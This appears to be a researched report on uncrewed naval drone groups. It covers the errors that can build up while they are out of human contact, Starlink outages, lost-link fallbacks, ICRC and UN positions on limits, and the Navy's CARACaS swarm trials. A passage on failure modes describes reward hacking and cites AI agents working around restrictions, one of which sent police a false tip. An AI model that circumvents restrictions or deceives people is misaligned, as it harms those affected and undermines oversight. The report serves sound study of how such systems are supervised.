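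Suppose a drone patrol boat is allowed to attack minelayers, and a flaw makes it mistake a fishing vessel for one about once every six hours. If a supervisor regains control after an hour, the boat has probably attacked nobody. If that takes 24 hours, it has attacked about four fishing vessels. If it carried only four missiles, more time without supervision would add no more attacks. The number of wrong attacks is therefore roughly the rate of mistakes multiplied by the time to correction, up to the number of weapons aboard.

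Errors can go uncorrected well after the link returns. In Scharre's account of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators were in the control room throughout, but they took eight minutes to discover that a valve in the emergency cooling system was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another valve had stuck open. A supervisor who regains contact with a drone group after a day without it would also need time to work out what had gone wrong.

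Scharre compares four weapons that could use the same sensor and software to attack radars. HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. Harpy, a loitering munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours before it destroys itself against a radar. The other two are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles and return to base. One needs a person to approve each target, and the other attacks without approval. If all four had the same flaw, HARM would have only minutes in which to find a wrong target. Harpy would have hours but could hit only one. The drone that needs no approval could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles.

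The drone that needs human approval to attack can search as widely as the one that doesn't, yet Scharre rates its potential for damage as close to that of the HARM missile. This is because a person who sees one bad strike can refuse to approve the next. On his account, then, long endurance adds to the damage from wrong attacks mainly when the software is also allowed to attack without approval.

Nobody can get a Harpy back, so launching one is already a decision to use force. The naval drones, like patrol vessels, are recoverable, so a navy could send them on patrol during a crisis, before any fighting. If they had authority to fire, their software might in effect decide whether the fighting began.

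### One mistake in every vessel

Identical vessels share the same flaws, so Scharre considers the damage that all weapons of the same type in use at once could do. He gives the example of eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers shut down when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Testers had missed the problem.

A group controller can also spread a mistake to vessels whose own software is sound. If the boat that confirmed the contact in the Martac and TurbineOne demonstration had been wrong, the other two would have followed it after the wrong vessel. In an armed group of eight vessels with four missiles each, one bad classification could in principle direct 32 missiles at the wrong ships. The controller could wait for a second boat to classify the contact, but that helps much less if both boats run the same classifier on the same kind of camera.

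### The Red Cross case for limits on time and area

Scharre is mainly concerned with weapons that fail. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, argues that even a weapon that works as designed becomes harder to use lawfully the longer it runs. Its position paper (ICRC, 2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention after a person activates it. That definition excludes software that only steers a vessel, so the argument doesn't apply to most of what happens on a month-long patrol.

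The ICRC interprets the law to mean that an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it, because people can't judge each strike after that point. Whoever activates the weapon must therefore be satisfied that every strike it might make will be lawful, anywhere in the area it covers and for as long as it is active. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on when an attack begins.

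Changes after activation can invalidate that judgement, and the ICRC says they become more likely and larger with a longer operation or a wider area. Suppose a commander checks a patrol area at noon and finds no merchant ships. An hour later, a ship travelling at 15 knots could have arrived from 15 miles away. After three days, it could have come from more than 1,000 miles away, and the commander could learn almost nothing from the noon check about which ships were there.

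The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to limit the duration, area and scale of autonomous weapons use, and to confine it to places without civilians. It also wants people to be able to supervise the weapons and switch them off. It considers advance instructions insufficient on their own because attackers have a continuing duty to do everything feasible to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. It doesn't consider an automatic shut-off enough either, although it says a weapon that nobody can monitor must have one.

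The ICRC's reasoning leaves more room for attacks on warships than for most other uses. It would permit autonomous attacks only on objects that are military by nature, which it says include warships. A destroyer is still a military object at the end of a patrol, whereas a civilian truck is a lawful target only while it is carrying soldiers. But a destroyer might surrender, or its government might agree to a ceasefire, while the drone group is out of contact.

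The ICRC also warns that commanders may be able to predict the behavior of complex swarms only as probabilities. It considers such swarms likely to be indiscriminate by nature if they use machine learning. This objection is much weaker against a controller that divides a search area by fixed rules.

### What governments have agreed about duration

Governments have discussed limits on duration at the UN, but they haven't made them binding. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems spent three years on a text. In December 2025, the group's *Rolling Text* included a measure under which states should restrict the "duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements" of these weapons, but it did not include a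 limit in hours.

Delegates kept revising the text until September 2026, when 128 states reached consensus, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In August the ICRC had objected, in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), that the draft no longer restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. That restriction matters for long operations, which are easier to justify when the targets' status is unlikely to change.

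Shortly before the group adopted its report, the Turkish delegate said that the text's references to control "should not be read as requiring constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The delegate also said the text allowed autonomous functions, including self-protection, within limits that a person had authorised earlier. On that reading, a vessel could defend itself during a long period out of contact if a person had authorised it to do so before contact ended.

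The convention's review conference in November could have turned the experts' work into a mandate for a treaty. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority at first backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and neither was in the decision when the conference ended on 21 November. States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open. Because consensus is required, any one state can block a time limit. For now, how long a weapon may run unsupervised depends on how each country interprets existing law and on national rules such as the Pentagon's directive.

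### Four failures that silence could hide

Suppose the four harbour boats from the earlier example go silent for a day. When contact returns, the supervisor finds all four gathered around a ferry at one end of the harbour, with the approach unguarded. Their behaviour has four possible explanations, each calling for a different remedy.

A coding error in the software could make the controller count the ferry as four separate contacts and send a boat to each. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has sometimes reduced to between 0.1 and 0.5. Even at a rate of 0.1, a program of a million lines would contain 100 errors. Reuters reported in 2025 that software failures and human error had combined to cause a collision between two drone boats in a US Navy test. People were watching that test, so they knew about the collision at once.

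The order may be badly specified. If it told the boats to follow any vessel that stopped for more than ten minutes, and the ferry broke down, the controller did exactly what it was ordered to do, and engineers could search its code without finding a fault. An automatic naval gun caused a similar accident in 1991, during the missile attack that Riley faced aboard HMS Gloucester. The battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses radar. The Phalanx gun on a nearby American frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff, and some of its rounds hit the Missouri. The crew had chosen a setting that did not allow for a friendly ship so close to the chaff.

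An intruder may have taken control, perhaps by sending false commands or position signals. Scharre also describes "behavioral hacking", in which an enemy exploits a machine's predictable habits. Someone who knew the boats followed stopped vessels could draw them away by stopping a ferry. In 2013, University of Texas researchers used false GPS signals to steer a crewed yacht off course. Iranian forces physically seized American sail drones in 2022. In the first seizure, a US patrol ship was close enough to respond, and the Iranians released the drone about four hours later. The idea that an enemy could take over a whole naval group's software is an inference from cases like these and from hacks of other machines, including cars.

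The controller may also have pursued something other than its orders. Software trained by rewarding good results in simulation may learn to earn the reward in ways its developers didn't intend. A controller rewarded for keeping vessels in view might follow a slow ferry because it was easy to track, despite a clear order to guard the approach. The evidence for this kind of failure comes from AI systems in general. In October 2026, the American AI company Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its AI agents had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. One agent sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July, and Fortune reported that the police objected to a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. A group controller that follows a fixed formula has little room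 to behave this way, but the concern would grow if navies used general-purpose AI models to interpret a commander's intent.

The supervisor could start with the boats' decision logs. If the cause was a badly specified order, the supervisor would probably find it quickly, because every step would follow from it. The logs would be less reliable after a takeover, since an intruder who could command the boats might also be able to alter them.

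### How far limits, crews and recalls answer the worry

Ammunition firmly limits the number of wrong attacks. A vessel with four missiles can make at most four, and a one-way attack boat can make one. The limit is much higher for the uncrewed missile ships that Hudson's modelling favoured. It also doesn't restrict the harm each attack can do, and a single missile that hits a neutral warship could do more political harm than a dozen that hit the sea.

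Long endurance can make a failure worse, because a vessel that can stay out for a month won't soon be stopped by lack of fuel. Scharre points out that an armed machine that ignores commands can cause serious trouble without attacking anyone, because friendly forces have to treat the area around it rather like a minefield. A Harpy in that condition would run out of fuel within hours, but a long-endurance ship could keep others away for weeks.

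An expiry time is more useful. If permission to attack lapses after six hours, a vessel that loses contact for three days may fire for at most six of those hours, and it can keep watching for the rest. This reduces the risk that the ICRC describes, because less can change in six hours than in three days. It also limits the harm from a badly specified order. It is less dependable against a software fault or an intruder, because either might affect the timer, so the timer would need to be separate from the controller. A vessel that attacks quickly could still use all its ammunition before the permission lapsed.

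Human crews out of contact also make mistakes, as Commodore Jones did at Monterey. Scharre accepts that autonomous weapons may fail less often than people, but argues that people tend to make different mistakes, while copies of a program tend to make the same one. Suppose each of ten ships has a 1% chance of wrongly attacking a neutral vessel during a patrol. If ten crews err independently, there is almost a 10% chance of at least one wrong attack, but practically no chance that all ten ships will make one. If the ships run copies of a program that always fail together, the chance of any wrong attack is only 1%, but it would involve all ten ships.

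The average number of wrong attacks is the same in both cases. A government that feared a single shot starting a war might prefer the software, while one that feared losing control of a whole fleet would prefer the crews. Real ships fall between the two cases, because crews share training and faulty intelligence, and vessels with identical software meet different traffic. The comparison with crews is therefore a fair reply to anyone who thinks human command is safe, but it doesn't remove the danger of a shared flaw.

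Supervisors can often recall a slow group before it does harm, because a long approach leaves time to turn it around. A recall is most useful when circumstances have changed. If headquarters reports a ceasefire, for example, the supervisor can broadcast an order that can reach even a group in radio silence. Recalls help much less with problems on board, because the supervisor won't learn of them from vessels that send nothing. A brief report every few hours would help, but it would break the silence that hides the group.

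## How long the vessels are really out of human contact

Those who want the vessels to decide more on their own expect long periods without contact, while those who want to keep people in charge expect a working link or a crewed ship nearby. The satellite outages that journalists have documented cut off contact for anywhere from half an hour to several days. Some hit dozens of vessels or a whole battlefront at once, without warning.

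### How a group stays in touch

The radio signals that carry video travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth limits their range. That range in kilometres is roughly 4.1 times the sum of the square roots of the two antenna heights in metres. A boat with an antenna 3 metres above the water can reach a ship's 25-metre mast from about 15 nautical miles away, but an identical boat from only about 8. An aircraft at 3,000 metres could relay the boat's signal from about 125 nautical miles away.

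Boats can also pass messages along a chain. Three boats in a line could extend a ship's communication range to about 30 miles, but losing the middle boat would cut off the one beyond it, and an enemy can locate each relay by its signals. Close to land, mobile phone networks can carry the data instead, but their coverage usually fades within a few tens of kilometres of the shore, and the operator can switch them off.

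On the open ocean, most vessels depend on satellites for contact. Traditional communications satellites orbit about 36,000 kilometres up, so a command and its reply take around half a second. Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, uses close to 10,000 satellites in much lower orbits. The lower orbits shorten the delay enough for an operator to steer a boat by video, and the number of satellites makes the network harder to jam or attack. SpaceX also runs a separate constellation, Starshield, for national security customers.

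A group needs links between its vessels and to its supervisor, and either can fail without the other. If only the satellite link fails, the boats can still coordinate by local radio, but nobody ashore can monitor them. If only the local radio fails, the supervisor can still reach every boat, but the boats have to go through the satellite to divide work among themselves.

### What cuts the link

In August 2025 a global Starlink outage left two dozen uncrewed US Navy boats idle off the California coast and halted their test for almost an hour, according to Reuters' *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026). Relaying messages between boats would have helped only if one of them had a link that did not depend on Starlink.

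A different global outage, on 24 July, had cut Starlink service along the whole front in Ukraine for nearly two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that crews had carried out combat missions without video (Reuters, *Ukraine says Starlink’s global outage hit its military communications*, 2025). Another commander's unit postponed several operations. SpaceX blamed a failure in its internal software. Brovdi later reported a second outage along the front, which began at 07:28 and started to clear at 08:02 (The Insider, *Starlink outage along front lines disrupts Ukrainian military operations*).

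In tests in April 2025, the US Navy had also found that Starlink struggled with the amount of data needed to control several boats and flying drones together. A Navy safety report reviewed by Reuters blamed "multiple-vehicle load", and also found faults in the radios and in another company's network system. A link that works for one boat may therefore be inadequate for twenty. Connections also dropped intermittently in the weeks before the August outage, and the cause was not immediately clear. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Reuters that the service's low cost and wide availability still outweighed the risk.

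A provider can also cut contact deliberately. Three people familiar with the order told Reuters (2025) that in late September 2022 SpaceX's owner, Elon Musk, ordered engineers to cut coverage around Kherson during a Ukrainian offensive. At least a hundred terminals lost service. A Ukrainian signals specialist in the region remembered the outage lasting several hours, while a drone expert working in the south said hers lasted several days. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but didn't identify any errors. The outage affected land forces, but a naval group using the same service would have had the same problem.

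Two weeks earlier, Ukraine had lost contact with attack boats on their first approach to the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Accounts of the cause conflict. According to Euromaidan Press' *UP* (2024), participants told the newspaper Ukrainska Pravda that Musk switched off a working connection on the night of 16–17 September. Five boats were 70 kilometres from the frigate Admiral Makarov, 60 to 90 minutes away, when they lost the connection. A deputy prime minister tried and failed to persuade Musk to restore it, and only two boats returned to base.

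CNN and The Washington Post reported a deliberate Starlink shutdown, based on a new biography by Walter Isaacson (Snopes, 2023). Musk denied it, saying that Starlink had never been active in the area and that he had refused a Ukrainian request to activate it. Isaacson then corrected himself, writing that the Ukrainians had wrongly thought coverage reached Crimea, according to TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*.

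On either account, SpaceX's decision about where to provide service left the boats without a link. Whether coverage already ended there when they set out is still disputed. A navy that knows where coverage ends can switch to another link before its boats get there, but it may have no time to react if the provider cuts the service during an approach. Providers may also restrict how customers use the link. SpaceX's president said in February 2023 that the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink for drone attacks. Ukrainian specialists later told Reuters that some attack boats carried Starlink antennas, and it was unclear whether that went against the company's wishes.

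Jamming usually affects an area around the jammer, so a vessel may regain contact by moving. Starlink has resisted jamming fairly well in Ukraine, although Musk has called Russia's efforts "a tough problem" that takes significant resources to counter. That experience comes mostly from land, and a lone vessel near an enemy warship might do worse.

Emission control differs from these failures because the navy chooses when it begins and can plan when it ends. The navy can also allow exceptions, such as data bursts of a few seconds at fixed times. But a Starlink terminal has to transmit to stay connected, so switching it off also stops it from receiving orders. The navy would have to broadcast a recall separately, and the supervisor could not confirm that the group had received it. Navies have good reason to keep their plans for radio silence secret, and much more information is public about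 outages.

### Spare links and the loss of the controlling ship

Leidos, which supplies Seahawk's software, reports that the vessel "maintains control through alternate communications paths". Its announcement, published in Seapower as *Leidos autonomy earns its place at RIMPAC and with carrier strike group* (2026), does not name the paths or give the time needed to switch between them. Leidos also reports that Seahawk has followed its waypoints without GPS and was still on track when it regained the signal. This matters during jamming, because a vessel that has lost both its link and its position can't reliably return to a meeting point.

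Ukraine also added links after the failure at Sevastopol. Its newest boats had three independent channels by early 2024, Euromaidan Press reported.

Backup links help most when they don't share a point of failure. Suppose a vessel has three links, each down 5% of the time. If they fail independently, all three will be down together for about five minutes in a 30-day patrol. If they share a mast that is unusable 1% of the time, the vessel will be out of contact for at least seven hours. Links can also share a power supply, a satellite operator or a control station.

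A crewed ship that controls a group is a shared weakness of this kind. If an enemy sinks the ship, the group could lose its short-range radio link, its supervisor and most of what the supervisor knew about the mission at once. Vessels with satellite terminals might still reach another ship or a base ashore. But to command them, someone there would need the authority, the codes and enough information about what the group had been doing.

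Civilian rules suggest what an orderly change of command involves. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, has adopted a voluntary code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships, which took effect in July 2026. The legal scholar Leite Neves da Luz explains in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* that a ship may have several masters in one voyage but only one at a time. Each incoming master should have enough time to understand the ship's situation before taking over.

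If the commander's ship sinks, there may be no time to hand over control, so a navy would have to name a successor before the group sailed and keep that person up to date during the mission. Sailing close to a crewed ship shortens the periods without human contact while the ship survives, but an enemy that knows the group depends on the ship has another reason to attack it first.

### What a vessel does when contact fails

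The IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* excludes warships, but its terms are useful for describing what a vessel does when it loses its link. A "fallback state" is a predefined condition that a ship enters when it can't stay within its operating limits. A ship that has gone outside those limits without reaching a fallback state may be in an "unsafe state". A cargo ship that needs a constant link would enter a fallback state when the link dropped, while a naval vessel built to work in radio silence might carry on as normal.

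The simplest fallback is to hold position. The vessel stops or circles while keeping clear of traffic, so the group controller has almost nothing to decide. This can work well in a short outage on open water, but a stationary boat may get in the way of others. The US Navy test collision that Reuters reported in 2025 happened after one of the two boats stalled. An enemy could also stop a whole patrol just by jamming its communications.

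A vessel that returns to base has to plan a route and avoid traffic, but it makes no decisions about the mission. Returning to base is practical for a patrol boat ten miles from harbour. A ship 2,000 nautical miles out would need about a week to get home at 12 knots, so it might do better to return to the last place where it had a link. That could get it away from a local jammer, but it wouldn't help in a global outage. If the controlling ship has sunk, the vessel may find nobody at the meeting point. If vessels always turned back when they lost contact, an enemy could also clear a patrol area by jamming their links, without firing.

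Continuing the mission leaves the most decisions to the control software. If the four harbour boats lose contact with their supervisor but can still communicate with each other, the software can keep doing everything the standing order permits. If permission to fire expired after a set time, only the search would continue after that.

Handing over to another vessel is useful when only one boat's equipment has failed. A boat with a working antenna can relay messages for the one without, or take over the group controller. The software then has to choose the replacement and get every vessel to accept it. If the group has split into two halves that can't communicate, each half might choose its own leader, and both might send a boat after the same contact. A handover doesn't restore supervision if every vessel has lost the same satellite service.

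Designers can combine these behaviours. A vessel might try its spare links for ten minutes, hold for an hour, move to a meeting point, and head for port after two days. The timings need as much care as the order. An hour's hold would have been just long enough for the August 2025 outage, but would have ended more than an hour before the July outage did. When the vessel reconnects, it should check queued commands with the supervisor before acting on them, because they may be out of date.

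### Underwater vehicles

Submerged vehicles are the hardest to contact because seawater strongly absorbs radio waves. Navies can send slow, one-way messages to submarines near the surface on very low frequencies, and sound can carry data between vehicles underwater, but neither can replace a video link. According to the National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005), a submerged vehicle could release a small buoy or antenna to the surface, send a burst of data to a satellite or aircraft, and get a GPS position.

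Orca has to come near the surface to run its diesel generator, and it carries a mast. If it made contact each time it recharged, its longest silent interval would depend on how long it could run on its batteries, even if its total range were thousands of miles. Ghost Shark, an uncrewed submarine that the American company Anduril makes for the Australian navy, has an unusually low mast. Anduril declined to disclose its range or endurance, according to The War Zone's *Our First Look At The Ghost Shark Uncrewed Submarine Underwater* (2024), so outsiders could not calculate even an upper limit on how long it might be silent.

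Underwater vehicles are also good evidence that software can operate for long periods without human contact and with little discretion. In 2005 the National Research Council found that the autonomous vehicles of the time could not adapt to events and carried out predetermined missions, such as surveying the seabed. People had made most of the decisions before departure. Deciding in advance works less well when the vehicle has to respond to other vessels. In the same report, the council imagined a large underwater vehicle that would start trailing a target and later pass the job to another vehicle. Trailing a target this way would need much more discretion than a survey.

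The Council also described greater autonomy as a way to reduce the need for communication. A vehicle that can process its own sonar images has less data to send. A navy could use this to leave the vehicle out of contact for longer, or to make each brief contact more useful by having the vehicle send a short summary instead of raw recordings.

### How to measure silence

Suppose a group of surface vessels on a 30-day patrol contacts its supervisor for ten minutes every six hours. That makes 120 contacts and 20 hours of supervision out of 720, or less than 3%. The group is unmonitored for the other 700 hours, but never for more than 5 hours 50 minutes at a time.

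If one contact fails, the gaps before and after it merge into a silence of 11 hours 50 minutes. If all four of a day's contacts fail, the silence lasts 29 hours 50 minutes. The longest silence is six hours multiplied by one more than the number of contacts missed in a row, minus ten minutes. The table compares these cases with a loitering munition that flies for an hour and loses its link at launch. The last column assumes two encounters an hour that call for a decision.

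| Case | Share of mission monitored | Longest silent interval | Encounters during that interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day patrol, every contact succeeds | 2.8% | 5 hours 50 minutes | about 12 |
| Same patrol, one contact fails | 2.8% | 11 hours 50 minutes | about 24 |
| Same patrol, a day's contacts fail | 2.7% | 29 hours 50 minutes | about 60 |
| One-hour loitering munition, no contact | 0% | 1 hour | 2 |

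Losing a day's contacts removes only 40 minutes of supervision from the month, but it makes the longest silence about five times as long. The munition has the worst percentage of supervised time but the shortest silence, because it carries too little fuel to stay in the air out of contact for more than an hour.

A vessel that can stay at sea for 30 days has no such protection, so the navy has to limit the silence through its communications plan and its lost-link rules. If these work, long endurance does not have to lead to long silences. For example, if a vessel's continuous satellite link fails once for an hour, its longest silent interval is the same as the munition's, even if it stays out for a month.

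Extending the patrol from 30 days to 60 leaves the planned gap at 5 hours 50 minutes, but it gives contacts more chances to fail twice in a row. Two failures in a row cause a silence of at least 17 hours 50 minutes. If each contact has a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such silence is about 25% on the 30-day patrol and 44% on the 60-day one. Real failures tend to cluster, because a jammer or broken antenna that stops one contact may well stop the next, and this would usually make long silences more likely than calculated here.

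The number of decisions made while out of contact also depends on traffic. A patrol that meets 20 vessels needing a person's judgement in a month averages one every 36 hours. It would probably meet none in an ordinary gap between contacts, and about one if a whole day's contacts failed. In a busy strait with two such encounters an hour, it would meet about 12 in an ordinary gap and 60 if the day's contacts failed. A munition searching a crowded battlefield for an hour might pass 30 vehicles, more than the number of such vessels the quiet patrol would meet in a month.

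Over the 700 unmonitored hours in the strait, the software would handle about 1,400 encounters. The longest stretch without contact determines how many of those can build up before anyone can correct a mistake. A day of bad decisions might leave part of the strait unguarded if the group may only watch and follow, but if it may also fire, the supervisor could learn of several attacks at once.

Contact also has to last long enough for someone to review what happened. In a ten-minute contact, the supervisor has 50 seconds for each of 12 encounters, or ten seconds for each of 60. Spending 15 minutes on each of the 12 would take three hours. The navy could make the contacts longer, but a longer transmission gives an enemy more time to locate the group. It could also assign more supervisors. If it instead had the group report only the encounters that its software flags as unusual, supervisors might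 not review a mistake that the software classified as routine, even after the link returned.

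## What the software controlling a group actually decides

While a group is out of contact with its supervisor, its controlling software decides which vessels to follow and which boats to send after them. People who favour wider discretion tend to treat these choices as scheduling, while those who worry about unsupervised time think they can determine much of an attack before anyone approves it. The clearest public evidence comes from two US Navy demonstrations, in 2014 and 2016.

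### From the James River to Chesapeake Bay

In August 2014 the Office of Naval Research (ONR), the US Navy's science agency, spent two weeks testing small boats on the James River in Virginia. The boats escorted a ship, and when an intruder came close, they surrounded the intruder, flashed lights and sounded warnings. Five is the safer figure for the size of the group, because the journalist Berenice Baker reported that five boats worked together as uncrewed vessels, in a fleet that also included crewed and remotely steered craft. Journalists often describe a swarm of 13 robot boats, but ONR's *The Future Is Now* (2014) counts "as many as 13" under either autonomous or remote control.

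A person still chose the target. Tucker's *Inside the Navy's Secret Swarm Robot Experiment* (2014) reports that a helicopter crew spotted the intruder, and Defense One's *The US Navy's Autonomous Swarm Boats Can Now Decide What to Attack* (2016) notes that someone had to tell the boats which vessel to swarm. The boats' equipment included a heavy machine gun and a microwave weapon, but ONR required a supervising sailor to initiate any fire. Smithsonian Magazine's *Who Needs a Driver* linked that rule to the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, but the directive doesn't require it. The Navy mainly boasted about staffing, since one person directed an escort that would ordinarily take 40. A boat that lost contact stopped, so the design allowed almost no unsupervised work.

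The 2014 boats pooled their sensor data, but the software on each boat then set that boat's course separately. Because they all ran the same program, they could all chase the first intruder and leave the ship unprotected against a second.

In its second demonstration, between 6 September and 3 October 2016, the US Office of Naval Research (ONR) tried to keep its drone boats from all chasing the same intruder. Four boats, each 7 to 11 metres long, patrolled a square of the lower Chesapeake Bay four nautical miles on each side, according to BINUS University's *U.S. Navy's Drone Boat Swarm Practices Harbor Defense*. In some runs, two intruders arrived one after the other, and the group sent one boat after each while the other two kept patrolling. Programme manager Robert Brizzolara told reporters that with the 2014 software, all four might have gone after the first intruder, according to Breaking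 Defense's *Swarm 2*.

### How CARACaS divides the work

Both demonstrations used CARACaS, short for Control Architecture for Robotic Agent Command and Sensing. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) developed it, and Tucker traces its origins to software for a Mars rover. ONR packaged it as a kit that fits almost any small boat.

The software on each boat combines radar and camera data into a "world model", a running list of nearby vessels with their positions and movements, which the boats share. Whenever the model changes, because a vessel appears or a boat develops a fault, the software draws up a new list of tasks and divides them among the boats again, according to Wolf, Rahmani and colleagues (2017), who described the 2016 version. A separate part of the program steers each boat around hazards and follows the collision rules.

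Building a shared model is hard. If two boats see one ship from different angles and the software fails to match the sightings, the model will contain two ships. This error is one possible reason the four harbour boats ended up around a single ferry.

The Navy has published little about its algorithms, but related academic work suggests how boats can agree on a plan without a leader. In *Model-predictive asset guarding by team of autonomous surface vehicles*, Raboin, Švec and colleagues (2015) had boats guard a ship among civilian traffic without being sure which craft were hostile. Their planner simulates the mission under several possible divisions of work, scores each one, and assigns tasks through a contract-like exchange between boats. *Census-Based Population Autonomy For Distributed Robotic Teaming* (2025) proposes a method closer to a vote, in which each robot takes a weighted count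 of its neighbours' inputs when the team assigns tasks.

The scores contain judgements about danger. Suppose one boat is free and two vessels approach the harbour. One is a dinghy with a 50% chance of being hostile. The other is a tanker with only a 2% chance, but it could do 100 times as much damage. Multiplying chance by damage gives 0.5 for the dinghy and 2 for the tanker, so the controller sends the boat to the tanker. Somebody had to choose the figure of 100, and with a figure of 10 the controller would have sent the boat to the dinghy.

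### One patrol, step by step

The Chesapeake patrol is much like the harbour example used so far. People made the first decisions before the boats left. They marked out the area, chose which behaviours to load, and gave the software images of the vessels it should treat as enemies.

A boat's sensors then pick up an unknown vessel, and the software adds its track, meaning its position, course and speed, to the shared model. The group chooses a boat to take a closer look. That boat approaches, photographs the vessel and classifies it as harmless or suspicious. The group lets a harmless vessel pass. If the vessel is classified as suspicious, a boat trails it while the others keep patrolling. The group sends status updates to the supervisor throughout.

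| Step | James River, 2014 | Chesapeake Bay, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the vessel | Helicopter crew, then the boats' sensors | Software |
| Share its track | Software | Software |
| Choose which boat approaches | No division of work; each boat acted for itself | Software |
| Classify the vessel | Person | Software, unless a person overrode it |
| Follow or surround it | Software | Software |
| Cover the area left behind | No joint plan for this | Software |
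| Report | One person directed the exercise | Software sent updates to a supervisor |
| Fire | Only a sailor could initiate it | No guns aboard and no attack behaviour loaded |

Classification moved furthest toward software control. After the 2014 test, Rear Admiral Matthew Klunder, then head of ONR, promised that there would always be "a human in the loop of designation of a target", according to Motherboard. Two years later, the software sorted friend from enemy, and the human was on the loop for classification, monitoring it through a low-bandwidth link and able to correct it.

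These boats could only follow, so Defense One's headline about boats deciding what to attack still went too far. But according to Breaking Defense, the enemy label that triggered tracking and trailing could also have started an attack if programmers had loaded an attack behaviour. The 2014 software had included such a behaviour. With it loaded, the same classification by the camera would have amounted to choosing a target.

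The classifier's task was also fairly easy. Wolf and colleagues write that the boats inspected vessels "to infer intent", but Defense One reported that the tests did not show the boats could judge a threat by its behaviour. Inferring intent probably meant little more than checking whether a vessel looked like one of the stored images. A minelayer disguised as a local fishing boat would have been a much harder test.

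### The 2024 request for interceptors

In January 2024 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for small boats that could wait in an assigned area and then sprint after a vessel trying to escape. The full request appears in sUAS News' *Production-Ready, Inexpensive, Maritime Expeditionary (PRIME) Small Unmanned Surface Vehicle* (2024). Each boat should carry 1,000 pounds for 500 to 1,000 nautical miles, loiter for several days with enough fuel left to get home, and reach at least 35 knots. DIU wanted at least ten built a month. It confirmed that the purchase was part of Replicator, a Pentagon programme to field thousands of cheap drones quickly, according to Breaking Defense's *Replicator’s ‘PRIME’ time* (2024).

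DIU invited separate bids for software that would let the boats hunt in "cohesive groups". The group had to search without being detected, keep up with sudden turns, and carry on after losing one or more boats. It also had to cope if the fleeing vessel used small craft or bystanders to block the pursuit. This last requirement is severe because a boat at 35 knots covers a nautical mile in under two minutes, and in that time the software would have to tell apart the fleeing vessel, its helpers, and bystanders such as a fishing crew.

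But the request put interception in its first tier of priorities and automatic recognition of ship types only in its third. A person could identify the vessel and leave the chase to the software, much as on the James River. The request also allowed for "effectors", which can include weapons, but didn't specify who would approve their use. Each boat had to continue its mission safely if communications failed, so a pursuit that a person had started might continue with nobody able to stop it.

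### What the Pentagon bought, and what companies have shown since

In November 2024 DIU chose Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero to build prototype software for coordinating "hundreds or thousands" of uncrewed craft (Defense One's *DIU orders software to drive massive drone swarms*, 2024). The craft would include boats, aircraft and ground vehicles, and four other companies received contracts for more robust communications (C4ISRNET's *Pentagon picks programmers to connect its Replicator drone swarms*, 2024). By August 2025 the Navy had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, the maker of the GARC boat, and it later ordered the Corsair boat from the Texas company Saronic. The Corsair's advertised performance, 1,000 pounds over 1,000 nautical miles and more than 35 knots, closely matches the 2024 request (WorkBoat's *Saronic awarded $392 million Navy contract*).

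Controlling one company's boats with another company's software proved difficult. The collision off California in July 2025 involved a Saronic boat and a BlackSea boat. In a separate test weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat pulling it, throwing the captain into the water. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents were caused in part by communication breakdowns between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. DIU then indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million, according to Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), which carried the Reuters report. The Pentagon did not explain the pause, so the pause alone does not establish that L3Harris's software caused either accident.

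Other trials went better, including the 2025 demonstration by Martac and TurbineOne, although AFCEA's account gives no running time. HavocAI, a Rhode Island company, tested boats together with aerial drones in trials reported that December. NextGen Defense wrote that the boats and drones carried out every stage "from detection to engagement" on their own while one operator monitored them. According to Naval Technology, HavocAI claimed the first live demonstration of combined air and sea autonomy without GPS, in several runs that allied navies watched. "Engagement" in a trial can mean a simulated attack, and the reports don't establish who authorised the engagement.

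In 2026 six of HavocAI's 14-foot Rampage boats escorted a US Army supply ship in the Pacific. When another vessel approached, the nearest boat left the formation to meet it "with no humans in the loop", chief executive Paul Lwin said in Seapower's *HavocAI USVs With SAIC Routers Escort Army Ship in Exercises*. When the other vessel turned away, the rest of the boats closed up around the ship and the nearest boat went after the retreating vessel as a "kamikaze". The demonstration combined three decisions that a commander might want to keep separate: meeting a threat, pursuing it after it had turned back, and using the boat as a weapon. HavocAI did something similar during Balikatan, a three-week exercise in the Philippines, but did not publish how many hours the group ran.

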